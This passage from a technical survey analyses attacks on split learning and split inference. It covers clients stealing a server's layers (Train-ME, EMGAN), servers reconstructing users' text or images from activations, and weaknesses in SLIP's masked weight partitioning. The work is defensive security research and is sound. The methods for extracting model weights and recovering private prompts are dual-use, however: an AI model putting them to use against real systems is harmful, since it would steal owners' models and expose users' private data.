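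Their algorithm searches along a random line for a point where the gradient changes, halving the interval until it contains one switching unit. The change in the gradient gives that unit's weights up to sign, because the client does not yet know on which side of the point the unit is active. The algorithm then finds the signs by solving linear equations based on the network's output values. If the server withholds its predictions, the client can still recover p with the calculation above, for any number of server layers, as long as the gradient differences are linearly independent. The client then computes the missing output value as log(p₂/p₁).

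Milli and colleagues proved that about h·log h gradient queries are enough to extract a layer of h hidden units, however many inputs it has. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it only covers layers with no more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

Later attacks on deeper ReLU networks use the outputs of a trained model and recover one layer at a time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) explains why they need this order. The boundary where a first-layer unit switches on is flat in input space, so its direction gives the unit's weights. A deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. It is flat only in terms of the previous layer's outputs, so an attacker has to recover that layer first.

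Even then, inactive units hide some of the weights. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) gives the example of a unit with weights (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅). An attacker can see only (0, a₂, a₃, 0, a₅) because two units in the previous layer are inactive. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) collects such fragments from many switching points, works out which ones belong to the same unit, and combines them.

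These methods require the network to stay fixed while the attacker chooses each query based on the last. A server in training changes its weights after every batch, so a client can't complete a long search before the weights change. The five attacks therefore fit a substitute to whatever data is available instead of solving for the weights.

### What 1,000 training images achieved

The main experiments used VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolutional and three fully connected layers. The joint model reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an attacker that trained a complete network alone on 1,000 of the training images reached 49.64%. The table shows Train-ME's results with the same images. The second column follows from the standard VGG-11 design, and the last column is the lowest agreement with the original model that the two models' accuracies allow.

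| Server layers | Client's share of the convolutional weights | Accuracy of Train-ME | Share of the gap closed | Minimum fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 92.05% | 100% | 84% |
| 5 | 49% | 90.82% | 97% | 83% |
| 8 | 4% | 70.28% | 49% | 62% |

When the server holds two layers, the client has every convolution, and 1,000 images are enough to train the server's part. The copy scores 0.16 points higher than the original, a difference small enough that it could be chance. When the server holds eight layers, the client has only three convolutions, but they still add 20 points of accuracy.

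The best of the five attacks therefore does not use the gradients. Its advantage over training alone comes from f₁, which was trained jointly on all the clients' images and which the protocol gives to every client. Neither limiting queries nor adding noise to the gradients after the client layers are trained would prevent the attack. A client could join for the last round, take the averaged layers and leave. These early layers help the client in the same way that a trained bottom model helped in model completion.

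The gradients matter more to a client without data, but their usefulness depends on how much the server's layers are changing. In fine-tuning, the server starts from a trained model and changes it only slightly, so gradients from different rounds come from nearly the same function. Craft-ME and GAN-ME worked well in this case.

When the whole network trained from scratch, the attacks that rely on gradients lost more than 40 points of accuracy. In *EMGAN*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced the failure to inconsistent gradients. They sent the same query at different stages of training and found that the mean and spread of the returned gradients changed drastically. Gradient matching then fails because the gradients come from many different versions of the network, and no single substitute can match them all. Milli and colleagues had fitted substitutes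 to gradients in much the same way, with far fewer queries than they needed with labels, but their target network was fixed.

### EMGAN during training from scratch

EMGAN uses the changes that defeated the earlier attacks. The client starts training its substitute in the first round of split training instead of waiting until the end.

1. The client picks one of ten generators, which produces images for a set of labels.
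2. It blends these with its real images, or with each other if it has none, and runs the results through f₁.
3. It trains f̃₂ on the activations and labels.
4. It sends the same activations and labels to the server and uses the returned gradients to improve the generator.

The server's layers change throughout training, so the images that best fit them change too, and the substitute learns from a wider variety of images. Li and colleagues found that starting early with inconsistent gradients produced a better final substitute than starting early with consistent ones, although the substitute learned more slowly. PCAT also benefited from following its target through training.

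Using ten generators counters mode collapse, in which one generator makes nearly identical images for each label. The blending step multiplies a real image by a random α between 0.4 and 0.6, adds it to a generated image, and clips the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The server's model tends to misclassify ordinary blends. Here the server computes the loss on the blended image, so the generator learns to produce images that the model still classifies as the intended label after blending.

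Li and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-11 with five clients, one of them malicious, and five server layers. The joint model was about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. Without any data, EMGAN reached 81.25% accuracy, while GAN-ME reached 45.45%. Starting early, with no other change, raised GAN-ME's accuracy to 74.06%.

The client layers alone cannot account for this result. A client with no images can train f̃₂ only on the generator's output, and the generator learns only from the server's gradients. The table shows that the gradients contribute less once the client has real images. The middle column gives the accuracy of Train-ME with an early start, which trains the substitute without the server's gradients.

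| Training images held | Train-ME | Train-ME, early start | EMGAN | Gain over the early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% | 1.3 points |

With 200 images, less than half a percent of the training set, the gradients add barely more than a point, so they mainly substitute for data.

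Training also lets the client make many queries. Each of the four honest clients had about 12,500 images and used them in 200 passes. A malicious client that sends batches at the same rate can make about 2.5 million gradient queries without standing out, whereas a customer of an online model may have to pay for each query. The attack does affect the joint model, because the server also trains on the false images. The model's accuracy was 89.18% with the data-free attacker and 90.06% with the attacker that had 50 images.

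### Uneven data and more clients

Clients often have different kinds of data. A clinic may see only a few of the diseases in a shared study. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving each client only some of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

| Classes per client | Joint model, attacker has data | Substitute | Joint model, attacker has none | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.66% | 19.49% | 63.25% | 65.47% |
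| 4 | 84.77% | 36.17% | 77.11% | 68.89% |
| 6 | 86.22% | 51.92% | 80.54% | 73.03% |
| 8 | 87.63% | 69.64% | 85.31% | 78.14% |
| 10 | 90.06% | 83.65% | 89.18% | 81.25% |

An attacker with real images from only two of the ten classes did far worse than one with no real images, which Li and colleagues call surprising. Their algorithm suggests that this is because an attacker with data takes the labels for its generated images from its own dataset, so it never trains f̃₂ on the other eight classes. This limits its accuracy to 20%, and it reached 19.49%. The data-free attacker picks labels at random from all ten classes. An attacker with data could do the same, so the unevenness of its data offers the server no lasting protection.

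The attack generally improved with more clients. With 50 clients, the substitutes reached 87.99% with data and 87.66% without. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to added variety, because each client took part in only some of the rounds and the server's model changed more between the rounds the attacker joined. To check this, they trained ten clients for half as many passes, with the attacker present in every one. They describe the resulting drop as 3%, which fits the data-free attack (79.37% to 76.92%), but in their table the attack with 50 images fell from 87.93% to 78.28%.

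Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack becomes weaker when the task has more classes or the server holds many layers.

### Protecting the weights or the inputs

As in vertical federated learning, splitting the model at an earlier layer protects the server's hidden layers but exposes the clients' inputs. Splitting it later gives every client more of the trained layers and leaves fewer on the server to copy.

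Li and colleagues measured both effects on VGG-11. They assumed that the server's operator would choose the earliest cut at which reconstructed images have a mean squared error above 0.025. This left six layers with the client on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The server therefore holds five layers on CIFAR-10, and with that number Train-ME with 1,000 images came within about a point of the original. The substitute's accuracy and fidelity fell when they moved the cut earlier, to five, four and then three client layers, but those cuts don't meet the error threshold for privacy.

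The right cut for protecting inputs also depends on which attack the operator expects. SDAR's error on CIFAR-10 was still below 0.025 when the client held seven of ResNet-20's nine blocks. The network is different and the pixel scales may be too, but this result suggests that six layers may not be enough against a strong attacker. Moving the cut later, however, gives the client even more of the model.

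Lower communication and higher accuracy also favour a late cut. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared eight cuts in ResNet-18. The latest cut needed an eighth as much communication as the earliest and had an accuracy of 84.62%, up from 81.65%, but it left 58% of the weights with the client.

*Exploring the Privacy-Energy Consumption Tradeoff for Split Federated Learning* (2023) treats the choice of cut layer as an optimisation problem in which the risk of reconstruction is minimised within an energy budget. The best cut is then as late as the budget allows. The formulation does not account for the secrecy of the server's layers, so a device with a larger energy budget holds more of the model.

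Making early activations safer can ease the conflict by letting the operator cut earlier. *ResSFL* (2022) pretrains the client layers on another dataset to resist reconstruction. With a VGG network cut early, two clients training on CIFAR-100 got 67.5% accuracy and a reconstruction error of 0.050, twice the threshold above. *KDRSFL* (2025) reports an error of 0.058 at 67.4% accuracy on VGG-11.

Li and colleagues expect such defences to protect the server's layers too, because the client would need to hold fewer layers. But they tested earlier cuts with ordinary client layers, so their results do not show how well a client could build on layers prepared this way. The operator also needs a suitable dataset to prepare the layers. Another approach is to keep the cut where it is and hide the values that the parties exchange.

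### L1 regularisation and withheld gradients

The 2023 work proposed weakening the client layers themselves. L1 regularisation adds the sum of the absolute values of the client's weights to the loss:

L_total = L + λ · Σ |θ₁|

The penalty pulls on a weight of 0.01 as strongly as on a weight of 1, so many small weights shrink to zero and the client layers compute fewer useful features. The server's layers then have to do more of the computation, and a client that takes f₁ gets less from it. A malicious client gains little by ignoring the penalty, because the layers it receives are averaged across all clients.

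Li and colleagues later judged that this defence significantly reduces the joint model's accuracy. This loss is hard to avoid because, as in vertical federated learning, the joint model needs the same features as the attacker.

Li and colleagues suggest withholding gradients from suspicious clients instead. EMGAN's generator learns to make images that the server classifies easily, so the attacker's training loss is much lower than an honest client's. The server sets a threshold at some multiple of the average loss and returns gradients only above it. The data-free attack dropped from 81% to 38%. The attack with a few real images lost only 8 points and still reached 75%. (The paper gives this attacker 1% of the data, but the size of the drop matches the 50-image attack.)

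The remaining 75% is about what the early start achieved with 50 images and no gradients. The defence seems to remove the part of the attack that depends on gradients and leave the part that depends on the client layers. It also stops working when honest clients have little data, as phones often do, because their losses are then low too.

The filter might also miss the subtraction method, in which a client sends the same activation with every possible label. All but one of those labels are wrong, so most of the queries have a high loss and would pass the filter.

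### Proving ownership afterwards

Two defences from 2025 are meant to prove copying after it happens rather than prevent it. Tang and colleagues have the server hide a secret string of bits in its layers. During training, an extra loss term adjusts certain weights so that multiplying them by a secret matrix gives numbers whose signs encode the string. On CIFAR-10, the server could still read the whole string after the weights were fine-tuned, pruned or rounded.

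Each of those tests starts with the server's actual weights. A client that uses Train-ME or EMGAN never has those weights. It trains new server layers from random values, so they should not contain the string. The operator would then find about half the bits correct, as with any unrelated network.

In *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the watermark in the client layers instead. The server can't edit those layers, but it controls the gradients that train them, as in feature-space hijacking. It adds a small extra gradient that trains f₁ to produce activations matching a secret string when multiplied by a secret matrix. To avoid detection, it limits the size of this gradient relative to the honest one. Dai and colleagues report that the watermark survived the removal attacks they tried, and that SplitOut, a client-side check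 for hijacking, did not reliably detect it.

This mark suits the attacks in this section better, because a client that attaches new server layers to f₁ keeps the marked layers in its copy. A careful attacker could use the finished copy to train a new network and then discard f₁, which is a harder test of the mark than fine-tuning or pruning.

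## Split inference with frozen or public client layers

Once training ends, the client's layers, f₁, stop changing and the server returns answers instead of gradients. Feature-space hijacking stops working because the server can no longer steer what f₁ learns. A client trying to copy the server's layers also loses the ability to query for gradients. A passive server benefits, however, because the client runs every later input through the same f₁.

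With language models, the client's layers usually began as the first layers of a model that anyone can download, so the server may have a close copy of them before it receives any activations.

### Observing a fixed function

When the client's weights are fixed, the server can fit its clone without having to track changes in them. A rough count of equations and unknowns shows when this helps a server that knows neither the weights nor the inputs. Suppose each input contains d unknown numbers, the client sends m numbers for it, and f₁ has p unknown weights. After n inputs, the server has nm equations in nd + p unknowns. The equations outnumber the unknowns only if m is larger than d and n exceeds p/(m − d). For pictures of 784 pixels, 1,152 activations per picture and 10,000 weights, that takes 28 pictures.

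The count is optimistic for the same reasons as with UnSplit, and no number of observations can resolve the ambiguities in contrast and colour. Even with enough equations, an attacker still needs a way to solve them.

The server has less to recover when the input is text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying the token at each position takes less than 16 bits, while the client sends 768 numbers for it. Some ambiguity remains if the client also keeps secret its embedding table, which maps each token to a vector, because swapping the entries for "cat" and "Tuesday" and swapping the two words in the text leaves every activation unchanged. The server's task then resembles breaking a substitution cipher, and word frequencies would help.

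Inference also normally runs without dropout, the randomness that seems to have made Yao and Li's joint search fail during training. The same prompt therefore produces the same activations every time, so the server can recognise a repeated prompt without knowing any of the client's weights.

Liu and colleagues' survey of split fine-tuning describes two attacks on trained models. After training has converged, MAERA trains substitute client layers with a task loss and a discriminator, much as SDAR does during training. FSA trains a network to translate the client's activations into the feature space of an autoencoder, so it doesn't need to copy the client's layers.

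### Public checkpoints as a shortcut

The substitutes in earlier sections mostly started from random weights. Starting from a public checkpoint, a published set of trained weights, can avoid much of the training. This relies on what Liu and colleagues call the "not-too-far" assumption, that fine-tuning leaves a model's weights close to the public ones.

BiSR, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses the public first layers to train a network that turns activations back into text, then refines the result using the gradients. In a U-shaped split, the same group used the public model's last layers as a copy of the client's and recovered labels by matching gradients. Another attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It attaches a public feature extractor to the server's own layers and fine-tunes the extractor on auxiliary data, so the attack resembles PCAT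 with a better starting point.

### GPT-2 with a public or a trained copy

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, tested how much worse an attacker does with only the public weights. They fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 on 128 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, and cut it after layer 3 or layer 6. They then froze the model and tried to recover 256 other passages, repeating the experiment with ten separately trained models.

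The attacker watches the traffic at the cut and has 32 public passages. It also has either the public copy of the client layers or the trained copy, which Politis and Pappas supplied directly. It lacks the server's layers and the labels, so it is weaker than the server in a two-part split, which has labels that reveal the text.

The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the public passages through its copy of the client layers and fits a linear map from activations to token embeddings.
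2. It applies the map to each observed activation and lists the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings.
3. If it also sees gradients, it keeps 16 of these candidates and adds 16 that the gradients suggest.
4. It builds the text from left to right. At each position it recomputes the activations for the candidates through its copy, and keeps the two partial texts that best match what it observed.

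The gradients can help identify tokens because the model is trained to predict the next token. At the output layer, the gradient is Wᵀp − w_y, as in the extraction of a single server layer. Its negative therefore points partly towards w_y, the vector for the correct token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors in its embedding table, and each layer adds its result to its input, so some of this signal reaches the cut. Gradients alone identified 50% of tokens at layer 6 but 24% at layer 3, which is further from the output.

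| Cut after | Copy of the client layers | Tokens: activations only | Tokens: with gradients | Whole passages: activations only | Whole passages: with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| Layer 3 | trained | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| Layer 6 | public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| Layer 6 | trained | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

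With the public copy at layer 6, gradients raised token recovery from 94.20% to 97.38% and nearly tripled the number of passages recovered in full. The second gain is larger because a passage counts only if all 32 tokens are right. If token errors were independent, these accuracies would give full recovery of about 15% (0.942³²) and 43% of passages. The measured figures are slightly lower.

The improvement comes from information in the gradients. When the attacker received the gradients of a different passage, it recovered 93.91% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradients. With the correct gradients rounded to four bits, it still recovered 96.38%. In split inference the server returns no gradients, so only the "activations only" columns apply, but the server can still read most of the text.

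The first token was unusually hard to recover. With the public copy at layer 6, both versions of the attack got it wrong in almost half of their reconstructions, though in a third of those cases the only error was a leading space. These errors alone limited full recovery to about 54% of passages. With gradients and the trained copy, the attacker fully recovered 58.55%, so the trained copy must have corrected some of them.

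### The value of keeping fine-tuned layers secret

Across the table, replacing the public copy with the trained one raised token recovery by less than 1 point and full-passage recovery by 7 to 21 points. The difference depends on the attack. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, ran two other attacks on the same models and passages: SipIt, which searches one token at a time for a token whose activation matches the observed one, and an adaptation of BiSR. The table gives token recovery at layer 6.

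| Attack | Public copy | Trained copy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 94.20% | 94.81% | 11% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.38% | 98.27% | 34% |
| SipIt | 95.25% | 98.14% | 61% |
| BiSR, adapted | 93.21% | 98.25% | 74% |

SipIt and the last stage of BiSR search for the closest match to an observed activation, so small differences between the two copies can produce wrong matches. The activations-only attack is probably limited more by its list of 32 candidates, since it can't recover a token that isn't on the list, even with a perfect copy. An attacker who has only the public weights can choose the method that the mismatch affects least.

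Politis and Pappas also attacked clients that compress each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker with the public layers and a fixed, previously trained compressor recovered between 20% and 69% of tokens, depending on the depth of the cut. In a separate test, an attacker with the trained layers and a compressor trained alongside them recovered between 24% and 68%, and did worse than the first attacker at five of the eleven depths. The two tests used different traffic and compressors, so they do not isolate the effect of the weights, but the results do not suggest that having the trained layers helped much.

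These results suggest that keeping fine-tuned client layers secret does little to protect the text. Yao and Li's joint search failed after a single weight update, but Politis and Pappas kept the attacker's copy fixed and recovered text from a frozen model. Their attack still worked with the public weights after fine-tuning on 128 passages.

That fine-tuning used only 4,096 tokens, so the weights may hardly have changed. In a longer test, Politis and Pappas fitted a simple linear decoder to the public layers, and it recovered about 81% of tokens from traffic over 500 training steps. This is some evidence that the public copy remains useful for longer, but the weights of a client that trains on millions of documents could move much further from the checkpoint.

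The experiments also don't show how much the secret layers contribute to the model's predictions. A public copy can be good enough to decode activations and still lack whatever the client's layers learned in fine-tuning. One could measure the effect by connecting the public layers to the fine-tuned server layers and comparing the predictions with the original model's, but neither paper reports doing so.

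A server could also use the recovered text to improve its copy. If x̂ᵢ is a recovered passage and zᵢ is the activation that the client sent for it, the server can start from the public weights and minimise

Σ ‖f̃₁(x̂ᵢ) − zᵢ‖²

This is ordinary supervised training, with the client's own activations as targets. Because f₁ is frozen, every prompt adds another example of the same function. Errors in the recovered text would add noise, but the server could favour passages whose recomputed activations already match well. Politis and Pappas did not try this, so it is unclear how closely the copy would match the client's layers.

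### Activation inversion with known weights

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan et al.) studies what a server can recover in split inference when it knows f₁ exactly. This is a natural assumption if the server's operator trained the whole model and gave users the first layers. In that case, the server's layers are the hidden ones worth protecting, and the user has only the prompt to hide.

Their attack, ActInv, searches for the whole prompt at once. It starts with a random vector from the embedding table for each token and runs these vectors through the known client layers. It then adjusts all the vectors for 2,000 steps to reduce the cosine distance between the resulting activations and the observed ones. Finally, it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table. Unlike UnSplit, it does not need to adjust any weights.

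Fan and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion, with the first five blocks running on the client. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions, and iCliniq, a set of conversations between patients and doctors. Precision is the share of recovered tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

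| Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 99.75–100% | 98.45–99.90% |
| Falcon3 | 95.69–99.25% | 92.10–99.14% |

These scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2. Fan and colleagues must have counted matches in some way other than position by position, because the reconstruction has as many tokens as the prompt and that method would make precision and recall equal. A separate score that accounts for word order was also high, at 0.90 or above for every model.

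Leaving more blocks with the client weakened the attack but didn't stop it. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with half of each activation set to zero, the attack's precision on AlpacaEval fell from 99.76% with two client blocks to 77.74% with seven.

Fan and colleagues connect ActInv's success to an earlier proof that, in almost all language models, different prompts produce different activations. The proof applies to sequences of real tokens, but ActInv searches among arbitrary vectors, so the proof does not guarantee that a close match corresponds to the right prompt. It also helps only a server that can compute f₁. Without the weights, a server could still be unable to find the prompt, even though only one prompt produces each activation.

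### Known layers in image models

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers who reconstruct images. One knows the client's weights, and the other can only run chosen images through the client's layers and see the activations. Both use StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces. They first search for a generator input whose image produces the right activations, then adjust the generator's internal features block by block, from the overall shape of the face to the fine details. Limiting the size of these adjustments keeps the faces realistic.

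An attacker who knows the weights can use the chain rule to compute how to change the image, while one who can only make queries has to try variations and see which come closest. The table gives the structural similarity of the reconstructions for a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CelebA.

| Cut | Weights known | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.945 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.534 |
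| 3 (deepest) | 0.697 | 0.393 |

The gap overstates how much hiding the weights would protect against such queries. An attacker can use the queries to train its own copy of the layers, as in the 2019 shadow-layer experiments. Qiu and colleagues did not train a copy, so their query-only attacker had to search without gradients.

*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) compares two ways a server that knows the client's layers can try to reconstruct the client's input image. One adjusts an image until its activations match those the client sent. The other runs auxiliary images through the client's layers and trains a decoder to recover the images from their activations. In the main setting, the client sends only the largest 5% of its activations, along with their positions. The paper also tests what the positions alone reveal.

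| What the server receives | Small photographs: matching | Decoder | Faces: matching | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.436 | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.840 |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.213 | 0.435 | 0.436 | 0.754 |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 | 0.076 | 0.751 |

The figures are again structural similarities. A decoder recovered almost as much from the positions alone as from the positions and values together. The positions alone were also enough to pick the right person out of 211 in 24.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% by chance. The decoder needed little data to beat matching on positions. On the small photographs, it scored 0.173 with 100 auxiliary images and 0.414 with 100,000.

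The positions of the largest activations also matter for someone trying to replace the client. When Hoefler and colleagues sent the server only ones and zeros marking these positions, the server's unmodified layers still classified 49.8% of the small photographs correctly, compared with 53.1% when they received all the activations. On faces, accuracy fell from 75% to 63%. A substitute may therefore be usable if it activates the right units, even when the values are wrong. This would help explain why PCAT's substitutes could classify well without closely matching the client's activations.

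A server that has neither the weights nor query access must train substitute layers before it can use any of these methods. Neither image study tests that case. In the 2019 experiments, substitutes trained through the server's layers could give far worse reconstructions than the true layers. SDAR and FORA later improved on this by also matching the client's activations.

### Client layers without a public ancestor

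The GPT-2, activation-inversion and image experiments all recover inputs rather than the client's layers. Fan et al. and Hoefler et al. give the attacker the exact weights. Qiu et al. describe their classifiers as privately trained, but give the attacker either the weights or unlimited queries. Politis and Pappas's suite includes a tool for copying the server's layers, but they tested it only on small artificial models.

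None of these language-model experiments tests client layers that were not derived from a public model. PCAT's experiments did include such layers in image classifiers, where both halves of the network started from random weights, and the attack still produced working substitutes from a small labelled dataset. A language model trained privately from the start, with its own embedding table, would be a harder target for the attacks on GPT-2, because the attacker could not fit the map from activations to tokens or check its candidates. The server could still try PCAT's method, training new first layers through its own layers on ordinary text. The small labelled dataset this requires would be easy to get, because the labels come from the text itself.

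## Device–cloud partitions designed to keep weights secret

A language model's owner may want customers' laptops and phones to do most of the computing without holding the whole model. Withholding a few complete layers is a weak safeguard if the customer can train replacements. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) instead divides individual weight matrices and keeps a small but important part of many layers in the cloud.

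SLIP is designed to resist an attacker who fully controls the device, knows the architecture and protocol, and can query the cloud freely. It treats the cloud as fully trusted. The cloud has access to the user's prompts, so SLIP protects the owner's weights but not the user's data.

### Dividing a weight matrix

SLIP uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

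W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction vⱼ, multiplies it by the singular value σⱼ, and produces an output in the direction uⱼ. The vⱼ are perpendicular to one another, as are the uⱼ. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. For each matrix that SLIP splits, the cloud keeps the first k pieces, W_C, and the device gets the sum of the rest, W_D. The device also gets the less critical layers whole.

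For example, the matrix [6 4; 4 6] has singular values 10 and 2. Its two pieces are

[6 4; 4 6] = [5 5; 5 5] + [1 −1; −1 1]

With k = 1, the cloud keeps the first piece and the device gets the second. For the input (3, 1), the full matrix gives (22, 18), which is the sum of (2, −2) from the device's piece and (20, 20) from the cloud's. The device's piece depends only on the difference between the input's two entries, so it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), where the full matrix gives (10, 10).

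However, this example hides very little. The device's holder knows that the missing directions are perpendicular to the ones in [1 −1; −1 1], and in two dimensions there is only one such direction. The missing piece must therefore be a multiple of [1 1; 1 1], and one known output of the full matrix is enough to calculate the multiple. Refael and colleagues show that the same attack works on larger matrices when k = 1, so SLIP always withholds at least two pieces.

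Perpendicularity still helps the attacker when k is larger. For a square matrix of full rank, the attacker can work out from W_D which k input and k output directions are missing, and lacks only the k × k table of numbers that connects them. Refael and colleagues use k = 50 for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in their cost estimate. The cloud then stores about 410,000 numbers per matrix, but someone with the device's part has to find only 2,500. Their formula for the remaining freedom, n − k + 1, can't be right, since it implies that withholding more pieces leaves less to find. Rounding the device's weights would blur the missing directions and make this shortcut less reliable.

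### Masking the exchanged values

A device with access to both the input and the output of a linear layer could solve for the layer's weights after enough independent inputs, as with the layers that VMask hides. SLIP therefore hides the values with random masks. The cloud and the device process a split layer as follows.

1. Before inference, the cloud draws a random vector r and computes W_D r.
2. During inference, it adds r to the layer's input a and sends a + r to the device.
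3. The device computes W_D(a + r) and returns the result.
4. The cloud subtracts W_D r, which leaves W_D a.
5. The cloud adds its own part, W_C a, and applies the layer's nonlinear function. If the next layer is also split, it masks the result with a new random vector.

The arithmetic is modular. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100 and the cloud masks (3, 1) with r = (40, 75). The device receives (43, 76) and returns (−33, 33), which wraps to (67, 33). The cloud subtracts W_D r = (−35, 35) to get (2, −2), then adds (20, 20) to get the correct answer, (22, 18).

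Every value of the mask is equally likely, so the device can learn nothing about (3, 1) from (43, 76). Each mask is safe for only one message. If the cloud used the same mask r for two inputs, the device could subtract one message from the other and learn how the inputs differ.

### What the proofs cover

A companion paper by Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), *SLIP-SEC*, gives a fuller proof. It compares the messages a device receives with random vectors from a simulator given only the device's weights, the prompt and the final answer. The two are indistinguishable, so the masked messages reveal nothing beyond what the device could learn from the prompt and the answer. If the masks are truly random, this holds regardless of the attacker's computing power.

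The 2024 proof covered only a device that follows the protocol, even though the threat model assumed an attacker with full control. Jain and colleagues add a check for false results. Before inference, the cloud picks a secret random matrix Z and computes V = ZW_D. When the device returns a vector y for the masked input ã, the cloud tests whether Zy = Vã. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and Z has t rows, a wrong answer passes with probability 1/pᵗ. For a prime near 2³¹ and a single row, that is about one in two billion.

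Both proofs assume, without showing, that the device's own weights are harmless. This assumption, called a "safe decomposition", is that an attacker who has W_D and can query the full model does about as well as one who can only query it. Refael and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about language models and support it with experiments.

The proofs also don't fully cover the arrangement that Refael and colleagues recommend, which splits only some blocks, near the beginning and end of the model. Whenever a split layer comes before an unsplit one, the cloud sends the device the plain activation, which the simulator in the proof cannot produce. If a single split linear layer sat between two unsplit ones, the device would know its input and output and could solve for the missing part. If the device already knew the perpendicular directions, 50 suitable inputs would be enough for the 4,096-column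 example. Splitting several consecutive layers hides the values between them, but the device still sees what enters and leaves the group. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a network in which every layer goes through the protocol.

### Damaging and restoring the exposed model

Refael and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for what the next word could be. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten pieces from just one raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. These figures are averages over all of a model's blocks, so a few very sensitive blocks may account for much of the increase. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the beginning of a model.

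A little training might repair the exposed weights even when their perplexity is high. To test this, Refael and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 after removing pieces in five configurations. They trained for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, using LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A sixth model with random weights served as a comparison. Before fine-tuning, all the exposed models performed at chance level. Models with between 2.5% and 8% of their parameters withheld were hard to restore, while those with more of their weights exposed were easier.

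The fine-tuning result is much weaker evidence than the proof about the masks, because the fine-tuning used only public data, while the definition of a safe decomposition allows the attacker to query the full model. An attacker could collect the full model's answers and train the exposed model to reproduce them. They could also search only the missing directions, which leaves far fewer numbers to learn than the cloud withholds. If the secret model was fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, the checkpoint's own largest pieces would be a natural starting point.

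An attacker might want to adapt the model to a new task rather than restore it. *CoreGuard* (2024) describes this as "foundational capability stealing", in which someone fine-tunes a partly recovered model. The exposed weights could be valuable for this purpose even if the model never regains its original performance.

### Delay, traffic and fresh masks

Refael and colleagues estimated SLIP's delay and cloud computation for a simplified version of Llama 2 made only of feed-forward layers, with 70 of 224 layers split. They did not run it over a network. For a 32-token input, they calculated a total delay of 222 milliseconds: 150 on the device, 71 for data transfer and less than 1 in the cloud. The cloud would perform 1.5% as many operations as the full model requires.

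The paper's transfer figure for SLIP is much too low by its own assumptions. Sending 141 messages, each with 4,096 numbers for each of 32 tokens, means sending 18.5 million numbers, or about 74 megabytes, but the paper's table lists only 1.8 million numbers. At the assumed 25 megabytes per second, the transfer would take about 3 seconds. The formula also counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once for the whole calculation. If each of the 70 split layers needs its own round trip, the delays add another 2.45 seconds. Each later token, generated one at a time, would need only about 2.3 megabytes, but the round trips would remain. SLIP would therefore suit summarising documents overnight better than conversation, unless the trusted machine were much closer to the device.

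The cloud's 1.5% share leaves out preparing new masks. To compute W_D r for a new mask r, the cloud has to do the same multiplication it offloads to the device. In this example, preparing new masks for all 32 tokens would take about 75 billion operations, compared with 240 billion for the full model. The cloud can do this work in advance, but its total share rises to about a third.

One way to avoid this overhead is to prepare a few random vectors and combine them in different proportions to make each mask. SLIP's overhead estimate lists 50 "sampled noise vectors" for each layer, which suggests that it takes this shortcut. The proofs, however, assume that every mask is independent and uniformly random.

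### Attacks on reused masks

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show how this shortcut can fail. They study systems in which the trusted machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor in the user's device. The TEE masks the activations and leaves most of the computation to an untrusted graphics processor.

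Suppose every mask is some multiple t of (1, 2). The processor receives (a₁ + t, a₂ + 2t), and subtracting twice the first number from the second gives a₂ − 2a₁, which removes the mask. Likewise, in higher dimensions, if all the masks are combinations of K fixed vectors, an attacker can find the K directions they span and filter them out.

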